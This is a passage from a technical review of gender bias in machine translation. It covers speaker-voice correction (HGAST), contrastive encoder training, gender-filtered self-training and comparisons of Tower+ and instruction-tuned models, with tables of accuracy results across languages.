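Two Hindi readers produced the human labels by judging 150 sentences for each method, with the translations unlabelled and in random order. The baseline figures for human labels and fluency come from the comparison with added words. The readers confirmed that adding a word makes the gender clear, but they preferred the unaltered translation slightly more often, in 42.3% of judgments against 39.3%. The added word can be redundant, as in *mahila engineer bani*, where the verb is already feminine. It can also be awkward, as when a second sentence about a clerk starts with the equivalent of "that man" instead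 of "he".

The first reranker's improvement was smaller in the readers' judgments than in the automatic labels. The human sample had equal numbers of three sentence types, and with that weighting the automatic gain would be 12 to 14 points, depending on the translation system, rather than 8.3. The classifier that graded the translations also supplied *G*, so the reranker was partly choosing translations by the same measure used to evaluate them. In an ablation, *G* alone produced nearly all of the automatic gain, and *Q* alone produced almost none.

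### HGAST and the speaker's voice

In written English, "I went" doesn't show the speaker's gender, but in Hindi a man says *gaya* and a woman says *gayi*. A speech translation system has the speaker's voice as well as the words. HGAST (Hierarchical Gender Arbitration for Speech Translation), announced in September 2026 by a team led by Chandresh Kumar Maurya at the Indian Institute of Technology Indore, uses the voice to correct translations of English speech into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. It corrects the output of an existing translation system without retraining it.

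Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026) describes a tool that works in four steps. HGAST estimates the speaker's gender from the voice, then examines the sentence structure to find which verb form should agree with the speaker. A language model then substitutes words, using only verified replacements. Finally, the tool checks that the correction has not changed the sentence's meaning, grammar or structure. Unlike lattice rescoring, which chooses the gender using a model's probabilities, HGAST takes it from the voice estimate and uses the language model only to make the change.

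Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026) gives maximum accuracies for female speakers of 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi. These are not averages, and they are hard to interpret without the matching figures for men, because a program that made every first-person verb feminine would also score 100% for women.

Some newer speech translation models may need this kind of outside help. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues tested whether the internal states of models that translate from English into French, Italian and Spanish encode the speaker's gender. Traditional encoder-decoder models did, but newer architectures encoded it poorly and used masculine forms more often.

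But a voice does not reliably indicate a speaker's gender. Conti, Fucci and colleagues, in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, warn that systems can misgender speakers through assumptions about the voice as well as through masculine defaults. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* similarly calls relying on the voice alone potentially problematic for certain users. For a woman with a low voice, HGAST's first step could change a correct *gayi* to *gaya*, and the later steps would have no basis for correcting the error.

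*Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) retrains the speech model on translations that a language model has first corrected to match each speaker's gender. Retraining takes more resources than adding a correction layer, but the resulting model has a separate mode for cases where it should not infer gender from the voice.

### Sentences with no right answer to select

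"The doctor had been busy" doesn't indicate the doctor's gender, but lattice rescoring still has to return one translation. If a debiased model's probability for the feminine version rose from 49% to 51%, every such doctor would change from a man to a woman. The reranker from *First the Worst* has no pronoun to match in these sentences, so it falls back on the most probable translation and keeps the masculine default. Neither the Hindi results nor gender accuracy covers such sentences.

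Sometimes the sentence being translated doesn't reveal a person's gender, but the surrounding text does. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a news sentence about a politician, Calderon, "who had led polls before election day". Earlier sentences show that Calderon is a woman, but the model's log probability was −12.3 for the German version with the masculine *der* and −14.6 for the one with the feminine *die*, which made the masculine version about ten times as likely. Once someone supplies Calderon's gender, the reranker picks *die* despite its lower probability.

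A user can also specify forms that the model does not know. Saunders and colleagues simulated this by adding one German translation with placeholders for non-binary forms to each list of 20 masculine candidates. The reranker found this translation in 92% of 1,826 sentences with "they" or "them". If the person's gender is unknown, the user can choose between a masculine and a feminine translation from the same list of variants.

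## Training multilingual models to represent gender cues

Changing the encoder is a more direct remedy than rescoring, which repairs a translation after the model has missed a gender cue. The aim is for the encoder's vector for "doctor" to depend on whether "he" or "she" appears later in the sentence. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2023), in *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation*, tried this with multilingual models, which use the same encoder for English sentences whatever the target language. They fine-tuned only on English-German data, and gender accuracy rose in all 12 languages they tested.

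### A loss that separates sentences by gender

Lee and colleagues started from ordinary English-German translations and kept those whose English side contains gendered words of only one gender, such as "she" or "brother". This left 415,401 masculine sentence pairs and 86,431 feminine ones. They then discarded masculine pairs until the numbers were equal. Each training batch had four masculine and four feminine sentences.

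For every sentence, they average the encoder's output vectors over all tokens to get a single vector *h*. If the sentence is feminine, the contrastive loss pulls *h* towards the other feminine sentences in the batch. It also pulls *h* towards a second encoding of the same sentence, made with different dropout (a random selection of the network's units switched off). It pushes *h* away from the masculine sentences:

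$$L_{GC}^{(i)} = -\sum_{h^+ \in H_i^+} \log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{h^* \in H_i^+ \cup H_i^-} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h^*)/\tau}}$$

Here *H*⁺ is the set of vectors with the same gender as sentence *i*, *H*⁻ is the set with the opposite gender, sim is cosine similarity, and the temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity count.

Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch contains one feminine vector with a similarity of 0.9 and one masculine vector with a similarity of 0.8. The fraction is *e*⁹ / (*e*⁹ + *e*⁸) = 0.73, so the loss is 0.31. If training lowers the masculine similarity to 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss drops to 0.02.

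On its own, this loss would soon ruin the translations, so Lee and colleagues add two others:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{MT} + \alpha\,L_{KD} + \lambda\,L_{GC}$$

*L*<sub>MT</sub> is the usual translation loss. *L*<sub>KD</sub> is a distillation loss, which keeps the model's output close to that of a frozen copy of the original. α is set to 0.4 and λ to 1.

Most of the accuracy gain seems to come from pushing the encodings of sentences with different genders apart. Accuracy on development sentences rose from 61.0% to 66.8% when each encoding was pulled only towards a second encoding of the same sentence, and to 66.9% when it was also pulled towards other sentences of the same gender.

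### Results in twelve languages

Lee and colleagues applied the method to M2M100, SMaLL-100 (distilled from M2M100) and NLLB-200 (a model for 200 languages). They measured translation quality with spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts subword tokens.

| Model | WinoMT accuracy (%) | Gap between men and women (points) | ΔS | MT-GenEval accuracy (%) | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL-100 | 46.2 → 67.4 | 57.5 → 18.4 | 9.9 → 6.4 | 57.9 → 73.2 | 33.0 → 33.0 |
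| M2M100 | 49.7 → 71.4 | 53.9 → 15.5 | 18.2 → 7.3 | 58.0 → 73.3 | 35.5 → 34.9 |
| NLLB-200 | 61.7 → 78.2 | 29.3 → 6.2 | 24.5 → 6.1 | 66.4 → 80.4 | 40.5 → 40.0 |

For SMaLL-100, these averages imply that accuracy for women rose from about 20% to about 60%, while accuracy for men stayed close to 80%. As with the template sentences in German and Spanish, the cue itself must have become stronger.

The ΔS column also shows that better translation alone does not remove the stereotype gap. Before fine-tuning, the model that translated best of the three had the largest gap. Across seven multilingual models, Lee and colleagues found that translation quality correlated with gender accuracy at 0.98, but also with ΔS at 0.91.

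These are the results by language for SMaLL-100. For comparison, Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the German version of Saunders and Byrne's 388 template sentences.

| English into | WinoMT, original (%) | WinoMT, templates (%) | WinoMT, contrastive (%) | MT-GenEval, original (%) | MT-GenEval, contrastive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 57.4 | 78.0 | 84.8 | 62.3 | 76.0 |
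| Spanish | 53.3 | 69.8 | 85.5 | 56.3 | 72.7 |
| French | 50.3 | 63.9 | 78.4 | 55.3 | 65.3 |
| Italian | 40.7 | 49.4 | 67.4 | 49.0 | 71.7 |
| Arabic | 45.6 | 51.6 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 85.3 |
| Czech | 48.9 | 57.1 | 67.4 | – | – |
| Polish | 44.2 | 50.6 | 61.1 | – | – |
| Hebrew | 47.7 | 51.5 | 64.3 | – | – |
| Ukrainian | 38.8 | 42.3 | 52.5 | – | – |
| Russian | 35.8 | 38.1 | 46.8 | 68.7 | 84.7 |
| Portuguese | – | – | – | 53.0 | 70.7 |
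| Hindi | – | – | – | 52.7 | 59.0 |

Hindi changed least, gaining 6.3 points, and accuracy for women was still 31 points below accuracy for men. Lee and colleagues offer no explanation.

Russian had the smallest gain on WinoMT but gained 16 points on MT-GenEval. MT-GenEval checks for any word that occurs in only one of the two gendered reference translations. Such a word can be a verb, which in Russian may be the only word that shows a woman's gender, so MT-GenEval can detect an improvement that WinoMT misses.

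MT-GenEval is lenient in another way, because it passes any translation that avoids the words of the wrong gender. Lee and colleagues therefore also counted translations that contain the right words and none of the wrong ones. By this stricter count, SMaLL-100 rose from 43.8% to 57.6%, a gain almost as large.

Comparing results on the two test sets helps show whether a model has learned to use context or only become familiar with the test format. In German, training on the template sentences raised accuracy by 20.6 points on WinoMT, which has similar sentences and many of the same occupations, but by only 4.4 points on the more realistic MT-GenEval. Contrastive training raised accuracy by 27.4 points on WinoMT and 13.7 points on MT-GenEval. Its training text contained no WinoMT templates, so familiarity with them can't explain the WinoMT gain. The MT-GenEval scores are slightly less independent,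 because Lee and colleagues used that benchmark's development set to tune their settings and decide when to stop training.

### How German training data helped Spanish

Fine-tuning on German with the contrastive loss raised WinoMT accuracy by 27.3 points in German and by an average of 20.5 points in the other nine languages. With the template sentences, the gains were 20.6 and 7.7 points, which means a much smaller share of the improvement carried over to the other languages.

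This is probably because the contrastive loss acts only on the encoder, and the decoder uses the encoder's vectors for every target language. If the vector for "doctor" now carries the information from "she", the decoder can use it to produce *Ärztin* in German or *doctora* in Spanish, provided it has learned the feminine word.

An ablation supports this. SMaLL-100 averaged 63.5% on WinoMT when trained on the contrastive loss alone, which leaves the decoder unchanged, but 52.0% when trained on the translation loss alone with the same gender-balanced data.

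A stronger test used Turkish, which has no grammatical gender, so its translations can't teach a model feminine forms. Fine-tuning on English-Turkish data still raised accuracy in all ten WinoMT languages. Fine-tuning on English-German data from the same collection of TED talks was only 3.6 points better on average. The original decoders evidently could already produce many of the right forms but lacked a clear signal for when to use them.

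Lee and colleagues also sorted the vectors for 40 occupations, taken from sentences of the form "He is…" and "She is…", into two clusters. The clusters matched the pronoun well after fine-tuning but hardly at all before it. They did not match stereotypes about the jobs either before or after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning slightly reduced translation quality in other directions. SMaLL-100's average spBLEU over directions between 20 languages, most of which the fine-tuning did not include, fell from 16.1 to 15.8. Without the distillation loss, it fell to 15.2.

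### The other person again

Because the method averages all the tokens of a sentence into one vector, the loss can't target one person in the sentence. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", it makes the whole sentence more feminine, including the designer, although "she" refers to the developer. The data filter makes this worse by removing every sentence that has both masculine and feminine words, so the training data has no examples in which a man and a woman need different forms.

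Lee and colleagues checked the second person with the test set that Saunders and colleagues had built for this purpose.

| SMaLL-100, ten languages | Right gender for the pronoun's referent (%) | Other person matches the pronoun (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.3 | 48.6 |
| Template sentences | 55.2 | 59.0 |
| Contrastive training | 67.4 | 72.7 |

Lee and colleagues compare the two columns and leave the difference of about five points for future research. The change down the second column is more informative, because the other person's matches rose by 24.1 points, more than the 21.1-point gain for the person the pronoun refers to.

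The model therefore uses the gender cue much better, but it has not learned which person the cue refers to. This doesn't matter when a sentence mentions only one person, as most sentences in the training data probably do. In a sentence about a female developer and a male designer, it could turn a correct translation into a wrong one, and the error would not lower the model's score on WinoMT or MT-GenEval.

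### Filtering a model's own translations

Contrastive training adds a new loss. Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021), in *GFST*, kept the ordinary loss and changed the data instead. Their method, gender-filtered self-training, works as follows:

1. Train an initial model on the available human translations.
2. Search English news text for sentences with at least one feminine pronoun and no masculine pronouns or nouns, and do the same for masculine sentences.
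3. Translate these sentences with the initial model.
4. Keep a feminine sentence only if its translation has at least one grammatically feminine word and no masculine ones, and apply the reverse rule to masculine sentences.
5. Cut the larger set down to the size of the smaller one, add both to the human translations, and train a new model from scratch.

The main version of the method therefore retrains a model rather than adapting a finished one. Choubey and colleagues also tested a less computationally demanding version, which fine-tunes the initial model on the filtered sentences mixed with an equal number of original ones.

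| English into | Initial model (%) | Retrained (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | BLEU, initial | BLEU, retrained | BLEU, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 75.5 | 85.4 | 83.2 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| French | 66.2 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 40.5 | 40.2 | 41.1 |
| Hebrew | 47.5 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 23.4 | 23.8 | 23.6 |
| Italian | 38.8 | 50.0 | 40.9 | 34.5 | 34.6 | 34.3 |
| Russian | 34.1 | 39.0 | 36.1 | 25.7 | 26.6 | 24.6 |

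Fine-tuning kept most of the gain in German and did better than retraining in French, but it kept only two of the 11 points gained in Italian. In Hebrew it lowered accuracy slightly, although the paper's text says that it "consistently improves" on the baseline. Hebrew also had the least data to learn from, since the filter kept only 29,000 of 1.8 million feminine sentences.

The filter rejects many correct translations because it doesn't distinguish the gender of nouns for things from the gender of people. For example, it rejects a correct German translation of "She had her share of sorrows" because *Anteil*, "share", is a masculine noun. In a sample of 100 German translations, it discarded 86% of the feminine sentences and 92% of the masculine ones even though the translations were correct, but it accepted no incorrect translations.

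Strictly filtering the translations improved accuracy. Without the filter, German accuracy was 78.7%, the same as for a model trained on an equal number of randomly chosen news sentences and their machine translations. Choosing sentences about women did not help when the translations could still refer to the women as men. Saunders and Byrne's gender-swapped data had the same problem, most clearly in Hebrew.

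Choubey and colleagues tried hard debiasing of the encoder's embeddings as an alternative, but it changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points in any of the five languages. The changes in the OPUS-MT models were also small.

Like contrastive training, the method trains on natural text, so exposure to test templates can't explain the gains. The gains also appeared on MuST-SHE, a test set drawn from TED talks. In Italian, accuracy on feminine words rose from 32.5% to 41.9% and on masculine words from 58.8% to 61.6%. In French, feminine accuracy rose by 3.4 points and masculine accuracy fell by 1.2.

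Fluent speakers then judged 100 WinoMT translations per language. By their judgments, accuracy rose from 79% to 93% in German and from 50% to 65% in Italian. In Russian it was 80% before and 79% after, while the automatic scores on the full set were 34.1% and 39.0%. The speakers accepted translations that would suit either gender, but these made up at most 11% of any sample, so they can't account for a gap of at least 40 points. Either the automatic labels often fail in Russian, or the speakers accepted masculine nouns for women as normal usage. In both cases, a small change in Russian WinoMT accuracy is poor evidence about a debiasing method.

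Lee and colleagues found the filtered data much less effective on SMaLL-100, where it raised German accuracy from 57.4% to 59.9%. However, this comparison puts the method at a disadvantage, because they fine-tuned the model instead of retraining it and stopped after 1,900 steps. At eight sentences per step, the model would have seen less than 1% of the 1.8 million filtered pairs.

### Sentences that differ only in the pronoun

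A more direct test of context is to change "he" to "she" and check whether the gender in the translation changes too. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) paired the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical halves of WinoMT in this way and counted a pair as correct only if the model translated the gender correctly in both sentences. A model that ignores the pronoun therefore scores zero, regardless of its default gender or stereotypes.

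| Unmodified model, English into Italian | Gender accuracy (%) | Both versions right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6 | 6.1 |
| NLLB-200 (600 million parameters) | 57.0 | 30.2 |
| mBART-50 | 60.9 | 38.5 |

OPUS-MT gives more than four in ten people the correct gender, but its translations follow the pronoun in only one pair in 16. Of those pairs, 82% involve a job stereotypically held by women. The model more readily translates "housekeeper" as masculine when the pronoun is "he" than "mechanic" as feminine when the pronoun is "she", as one would expect from a model with a masculine default.

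Neither Lee and colleagues nor Choubey and colleagues report this score for a debiased model, but accuracy sets limits on it. If a model gets 85% of the sentences right, its errors affect at most 30% of the pairs, even if each error falls in a different pair, so at least 70% of the pairs must be right. The contrastively trained SMaLL-100 is at about this level in German and Spanish. The original model, with 57.4% accuracy in German, could have had at most about 57% of the pairs right. These limits are approximate because WinoMT also has sentences outside the pairs. In these two languages, the trained model must follow the pronoun more often than the original did. In Russian, an accuracy of 46.8% is too low to establish the same improvement.

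### From genderless languages into English

In "Translate With Care", Zahraei and Emami studied the opposite direction, translation into English from Turkish, Persian and Indonesian. Each of these languages uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", so the model has to work out the gender from the context. For example, if "Isabella loves sports and Ali loves music" is followed by a statement that one of them wants to be a professional athlete, the person is Isabella and the correct pronoun is "she". When nothing identifies the person, only "one" is counted as correct, not "they".

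The 1,810 sentences used to fine-tune mBART-50 all had personal names. The test included 1,174 sentences with titles and roles that were absent from training, such as "Duke and Duchess" or "groom and bride", and 514 sentences written by people instead of GPT-4. These are averages over six source languages:

| Correct pronoun (%) | Before, all test sentences | After, all test sentences | After, new titles and roles | After, human-written |
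|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clue identifies the person | 42.4 | 79.3 | 73.2 | 87.9 |
| No clue, but a stereotype suggests someone | 0.7 | 93.4 | 90.9 | 98.2 |
| No clue and no stereotype | 0.4 | 91.9 | 84.4 | 98.4 |

The jump from near zero in the last two rows mostly reflects familiarity with the "one" rule. The first row is better evidence, because the rule does not apply there. The original model wrote "he" or "she" in 85% of these sentences and was right in 42% of all of them, so its gendered pronouns were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The fine-tuned model wrote "he" or "she" in 95% and was right in about 83% of those. It wrote "one" in only 4% of the sentences with a clue, so it had not learned to write "one" everywhere.

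But the test still depends on the training format, even with new titles. Nearly every sentence introduces a man and a woman and then says something about one of them. Sentences with a clue often give each person a different job or hobby, while many sentences without a clue say only that the two are friends or colleagues. A model could learn to tell the two types apart partly from this difference in structure. The score was also lower on titles and roles (73.2%) than on the human-written sentences (87.9%), which suggests that some of the skill depends on familiar kinds of names.

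The improvement did carry over between languages. A version trained only on Indonesian raised accuracy on Persian sentences with a gender clue from 46.7% to 75.9%. The main version scored 80.6% on Estonian and 71.6% on Azerbaijani, neither of which was in the training data. Finnish may be a third such language, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the training data included it. The languages here share a decoder that generates English, whereas those in Lee and colleagues' experiments shared an encoder for English input. The shared decoder may be why what the model learns about English pronouns transfers so well.

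### Probabilities

All three studies scored finished translations rather than measuring the models' output probabilities. The gains are large enough that those probabilities must have changed on many unambiguous sentences. It is unknown how the trained models distribute probability when nothing indicates the gender. Contrastive training used no neutral sentences, and Lee and colleagues excluded ambiguous ones from their study.

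*Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) measures gender bias on WinoMT using probabilities from a separate model, NLLB-200. The tested model translates an English sentence, and NLLB-200 computes how probable that translation is given versions of the sentence that state the person's gender. The translation counts as correct if it is more probable given the version with the right gender. By this measure, small models trained on several translations of each sentence were less biased than those trained on one. Sampled translations helped more than those from beam search, which overuse the most likely words. The score replaces WinoMT's alignment and parsing tools, but it doesn't measure how close the tested model came to choosing the other gender.

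Staliūnaitė and colleagues measured M2M100's entropy and surprisal but debiased only OPUS-MT, while Lee and colleagues debiased a version of M2M100 but measured only its translations. Measuring the entropy and surprisal of a debiased M2M100 could close this gap.

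## Larger and instruction-tuned models compared with a debiasing edit

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested Tower+, a much larger language model with 9 billion parameters and no gender-specific edit. It chose the correct gender far more often than OPUS-MT did, with or without hard debiasing. It was also more uncertain when the gender was ambiguous than when it was clear. But Tower+ differs from OPUS-MT in almost every respect, so these results do not show which difference is responsible.

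### Tower+ on WinoMT

The first column gives the study's reported accuracy on unambiguous sentences, which appears to cover only the stereotypical ones. The last column gives the entropy difference (ΔH), recalculated from the two entropies measured with S3E.

| English into | Stereotypical accuracy (%) | Anti-stereotypical accuracy (%) | Entropy, unambiguous | Entropy, ambiguous | ΔH as published | ΔH recalculated |
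|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 86.91 | 88.08 | 1.67 | 1.82 | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| French | 75.77 | 75.13 | 2.72 | 3.46 | −0.74 | −0.24 |
| Ukrainian | 57.58 | 58.97 | 4.12 | 4.85 | −0.73 | −0.16 |
| Russian | 51.44 | 52.68 | 3.15 | 3.63 | −0.48 | −0.14 |

Tower+ beat the debiased OPUS-MT models by 3 to 19 points on stereotypical sentences and by 19 to 35 points on anti-stereotypical ones, so the headline figures understate its lead on anti-stereotypical sentences. Its accuracy on the two types of sentence differs by less than 1.5 points in every language, while the debiased OPUS-MT models still have gaps of 12 to 17 points.

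The published ΔH values for Tower+ are undivided differences between the two entropies. For the other models, Staliūnaitė and colleagues divided the difference by an entropy, as the definition requires. Dividing the Tower+ differences by the average entropy leaves ΔH negative in all four languages but shrinks the French value from −0.74 to −0.24. Staliūnaitė and colleagues write that ΔH reaches an absolute value of 0.74 on WinoMT but only 0.25 on mGeNTE. The two maxima are about equal when the same formula is used throughout.

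The study does not report gender entropy for Tower+, so some of the extra variation on ambiguous sentences could be in wording rather than gender.

The surprisal difference (ΔI) agrees with the accuracy scores. Calculated from the listed surprisals, ΔI for Tower+ is −0.26 in Spanish, −0.24 in French, −0.11 in Ukrainian and −0.08 in Russian, at least twice as large in magnitude as for OPUS-MT in each language. Log probabilities of the human translations rank the languages in almost the opposite order. The average difference makes the correct version only 1.5 times as likely as the wrong one in Spanish, where Tower+ was most accurate, but about 12,000 times as likely in Russian, where it was least accurate.

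On mGeNTE, Tower+ was 7 to 11 points more accurate than OPUS-MT in Spanish, German and Italian. In Greek it was 1.6 points less accurate, and its COMET score was also 12 points lower. Its advantage on gender may come largely from how well it translates the language overall.

### Four differences at once

Tower+ and OPUS-MT differ most obviously in size, but also in architecture, data and training. Tower+ is a decoder-only model, in which a single network reads an instruction containing the English sentence and continues the text with a translation. OPUS-MT has a separate encoder and was trained only on translations.

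Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Tower+*, describe building their model from Google's Gemma 2 9B, which was already pretrained on a large body of general text. They continued its pretraining on 32 billion tokens, about a third of them from translated sentence pairs. They then instruction-tuned it, training it on 1.3 million examples of requests and good answers, 22% of which were translation. Next they trained the model to prefer the better of two outputs, using data that included corrections and choices by professional linguists. The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

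Any of the earlier stages could have improved gender accuracy. A linguist who changes *el doctor* to *la doctora* creates the same kind of example that a debiasing dataset contains, though Rei and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Other steps could have reduced accuracy. For example, Rei and colleagues filtered the translated text with CometKiwi, and Zaranis and colleagues found that quality estimators in that family tend to score masculine translations higher than feminine ones.

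Rei and colleagues measured how individual stages affected general translation quality. The preference stage improved it substantially, and the final stage did not improve it. They did not measure gender accuracy at any stage.

Tower+ may have been trained on some of the sentences used to compare general quality. Its instruction data include test sets from the WMT translation competition, except those of 2024, and Staliūnaitė and colleagues computed COMET on WMT sets going back to 2009. On the 2024 set, Tower+ still led by a wide margin, with 87.1 against 67.0 for OPUS-MT in Ukrainian.

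### Testing the cue and the default separately

*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna and colleagues, March 2026) makes a more controlled comparison by starting from one model and adding training in steps. This follow-up study covers translation from English into Italian and combines the group's earlier test, in which only the pronoun changes, with a new measure of the model's default.

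They call the first measure minimal pair accuracy (MPA) and define it in words. As a formula, it is

$$\text{MPA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[g(x_i^{\text{she}}) = F\right]\cdot \mathbf{1}\!\left[g(x_i^{\text{he}}) = M\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of pairs (1,584), *g* is the gender of the occupation in the translation, and each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise.

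For the second measure, Prior Bias, they rewrote WinoMT with "they" and "them" in place of the gendered pronouns. If *n*<sub>M</sub> translations have a masculine occupation and *n*<sub>F</sub> a feminine one, the masculine Prior Bias is

$$B_M = \frac{n_M}{n_M + n_F}$$

Translations in which the software finds no gender do not count.

In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books," OPUS-MT translates "the librarian" as *la bibliotecaria*. When "she" is changed to "he", the translation is *il bibliotecario*. Both brackets equal 1, so the pair counts as correct. For "mechanic", none of the encoder-decoder models produced the feminine *la meccanica* with "she", so the first bracket is 0 and the pair fails even if the "he" version is right. Ordinary accuracy would give the model half credit in that case. A version with "because they know a lot about books"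 has no right answer and only adds one to *n*<sub>M</sub> or *n*<sub>F</sub>.

A pair is right when the cue outweighs the combined effect of the default and the stereotype, whichever gender that effect favors. MPA can therefore rise because the cue has become stronger or because the combined effect has become weaker.

### Three language models and three translation models

Manna and colleagues tested three decoder-only models with 7 billion parameters each. One is Llama 2, a general language model. *Tower* (2024) describes the other two. TowerBase is Llama 2 further pretrained on multilingual text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase instruction-tuned on translation-related tasks. The encoder-decoder scores come from the 2025 study, which did not measure Prior Bias.

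| English into Italian | Accuracy (%) | Men (%) | Women (%) | MPA (%) | Masculine with "they" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6 | 70.1 | 20.6 | 6.1 | – |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0 | 79.6 | 41.8 | 30.2 | – |
| mBART-50 | 60.9 | 83.2 | 46.5 | 38.5 | – |
| Llama 2 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 13.1 | 85.3 |
| TowerBase | 47.4 | 78.4 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 85.6 |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6 | 72.9 | 52.0 | 36.7 | 75.2 |

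(The accuracy column evidently counts WinoMT's 240 neutral sentences as errors, which is why it falls below the midpoint of the scores for men and women.)

Larger models did not always do better. Llama 2 has more than ten times as many parameters as this version of NLLB-200, yet it got fewer than half as many pairs right. But all three language models are the same size, so the study does not show how size affects accuracy within one kind of model. Llama 2 also dates from 2023 and was trained mostly on English text.

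Further pretraining on translations did not help with gender either, although it improves general translation quality. Instruction tuning tripled MPA and lowered the masculine share on neutral sentences by about ten points.

TowerInstruct improved on TowerBase most for stereotypically male jobs, where the models had been weakest. TowerBase got about 195 pairs right, only 44 of them for these jobs. TowerInstruct got about 581 right, including 288 for these jobs, compared with roughly 232 for mBART-50. A weaker masculine default could explain part of the gain, but a pair counts as right only if the "he" version also stays masculine.

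TowerInstruct translated the gender correctly for about 535 more women than TowerBase did, but for about 100 fewer men. Some of the added errors on men may come from the software failing to detect a gender, because the share of translations with no detected gender rose from 10.3% to 12.8%.

The effect of stereotypes changed much less than the default did. TowerInstruct scored 75.9% on stereotypical sentences and 49.7% on anti-stereotypical ones, a gap of 26 points. The gap was 29 points for TowerBase and 25 for Llama 2.

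Prior Bias averages over all occupations, so it cannot detect this kind of problem by itself. A model that translated every "they" mechanic as a man and every "they" nurse as a woman would score close to the ideal 50% on a balanced set. Prior Bias is also calculated from finished translations, so, like gender accuracy, it misses shifts in probability that leave the output unchanged.

### Attention to the pronoun

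Manna and colleagues also examined the models' internal workings. All six models are transformers, in which attention weights determine how much each token draws on every other token. Many parallel components called heads, arranged in layers, compute these weights.

Two attention heads in layer 15 of the language models gave unusually high weight to "she" or "her" when the model wrote the occupation. In one of them, the weight rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. The same heads gave the pronoun a weight of at most 0.04 when the model wrote the other person's occupation, so their attention to the pronoun depended on which occupation the model was writing.

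So most of the increase came from the further pretraining, which had not improved the translations. Manna and colleagues suggest that TowerBase had learned to detect the cue and that instruction tuning taught the model to use it. This is plausible but unproven, because attention weights show only a correlation and the comparison covers only pairs that each model translated correctly.

In OPUS-MT, this depended mostly on a single head in the encoder's second layer, while NLLB-200 and mBART-50 used several heads in deeper layers. The 2025 study proposes fine-tuning such heads or guaranteeing the pronoun a minimum share of attention. Either could serve as a debiasing method, but the researchers have not tried them.

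### Instruction tuning does not always help

The Tower comparison covers one family of models in one language pair, and other studies found more mixed results. *A Tale of Pronouns* (Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2023) compared OPUS-MT with two instruction-tuned models that also have an encoder and a decoder, Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) and mT0 (13 billion).

| Model | Spanish accuracy (%) | Spanish ΔS | German accuracy (%) | German ΔS |
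|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 56.8 | 19.7 | 62.0 | 15.2 |
| Flan-T5 | 65.1 | 35.1 | 66.9 | −0.2 |
| mT0 | 52.5 | 42.7 | 56.3 | 25.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.2 | 48.5 | 48.3 | 24.6 |

Flan-T5 was more accurate than OPUS-MT, but mT0 was less accurate, despite being larger and instruction-tuned. In Spanish, mT0 gave the correct gender for only 12% of women in stereotypically male jobs. All three newer models had a wider stereotype gap in Spanish than OPUS-MT. Attanasio and colleagues traced which source words influenced each translated occupation and found that the pronoun contributed little when the gender was wrong. Translations became significantly fairer when the prompt included four human-translated examples, chosen because the model tended to overlook their pronouns.

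The wording of the prompt also affects gender accuracy. With the chat version of Llama 2, Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024), in *The power of Prompts*, found that a carefully designed prompt raised WinoMT accuracy by 12.4 points in Catalan and 11.7 in Spanish over a simpler one. They also found more gender bias in language models without instruction tuning than in dedicated translation models. Manna and colleagues gave Llama 2 and TowerBase a plain request without examples but gave TowerInstruct the chat format used in its training, which may have put the first two at a disadvantage.

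In natural text, the evidence that larger and instruction-tuned models use gender cues better is clearer than the evidence that they default to masculine forms less often. For *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a linguist annotated the people in English sentences from TED talks and in their Italian translations. Where the English showed that someone was a woman and the Italian expressed a gender, TowerInstruct was right 104 times and wrong 8 times, while mBART was right 88 times and wrong 25 times. Where the English left the gender open, each model produced 250 gendered forms, and 86% of TowerInstruct's and 88% of mBART's were masculine.

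Those shares are typical. On sentences without a gender cue, every model that Sant and colleagues tested, including NLLB-200, produced between about 75% and 94% masculine forms. All the systems in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* produced masculine forms more often than feminine ones when translating occupations from Basque, by a wider margin than the real employment figures would justify.

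In *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders*, Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues (2023) gave English language models sentences such as "I am emotional" and compared the probabilities that the speaker was "he" or "she". Larger models followed stereotypes more closely, and instruction tuning made this worse. Because the sentences contain no gender cue, the test measures stereotyping but not whether a model can use a cue to override a stereotype. A model could therefore improve on Manna and colleagues' pairs and still get worse on this test.

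Pikuliak and colleagues also tested four translation systems and found that those that used fewer masculine forms tended to be more stereotypical, because the additional feminine forms appeared mostly in sentences about beauty, tidiness and similar topics. Prior Bias could likewise fall while stereotyping increases.

### How Tower+ fits in

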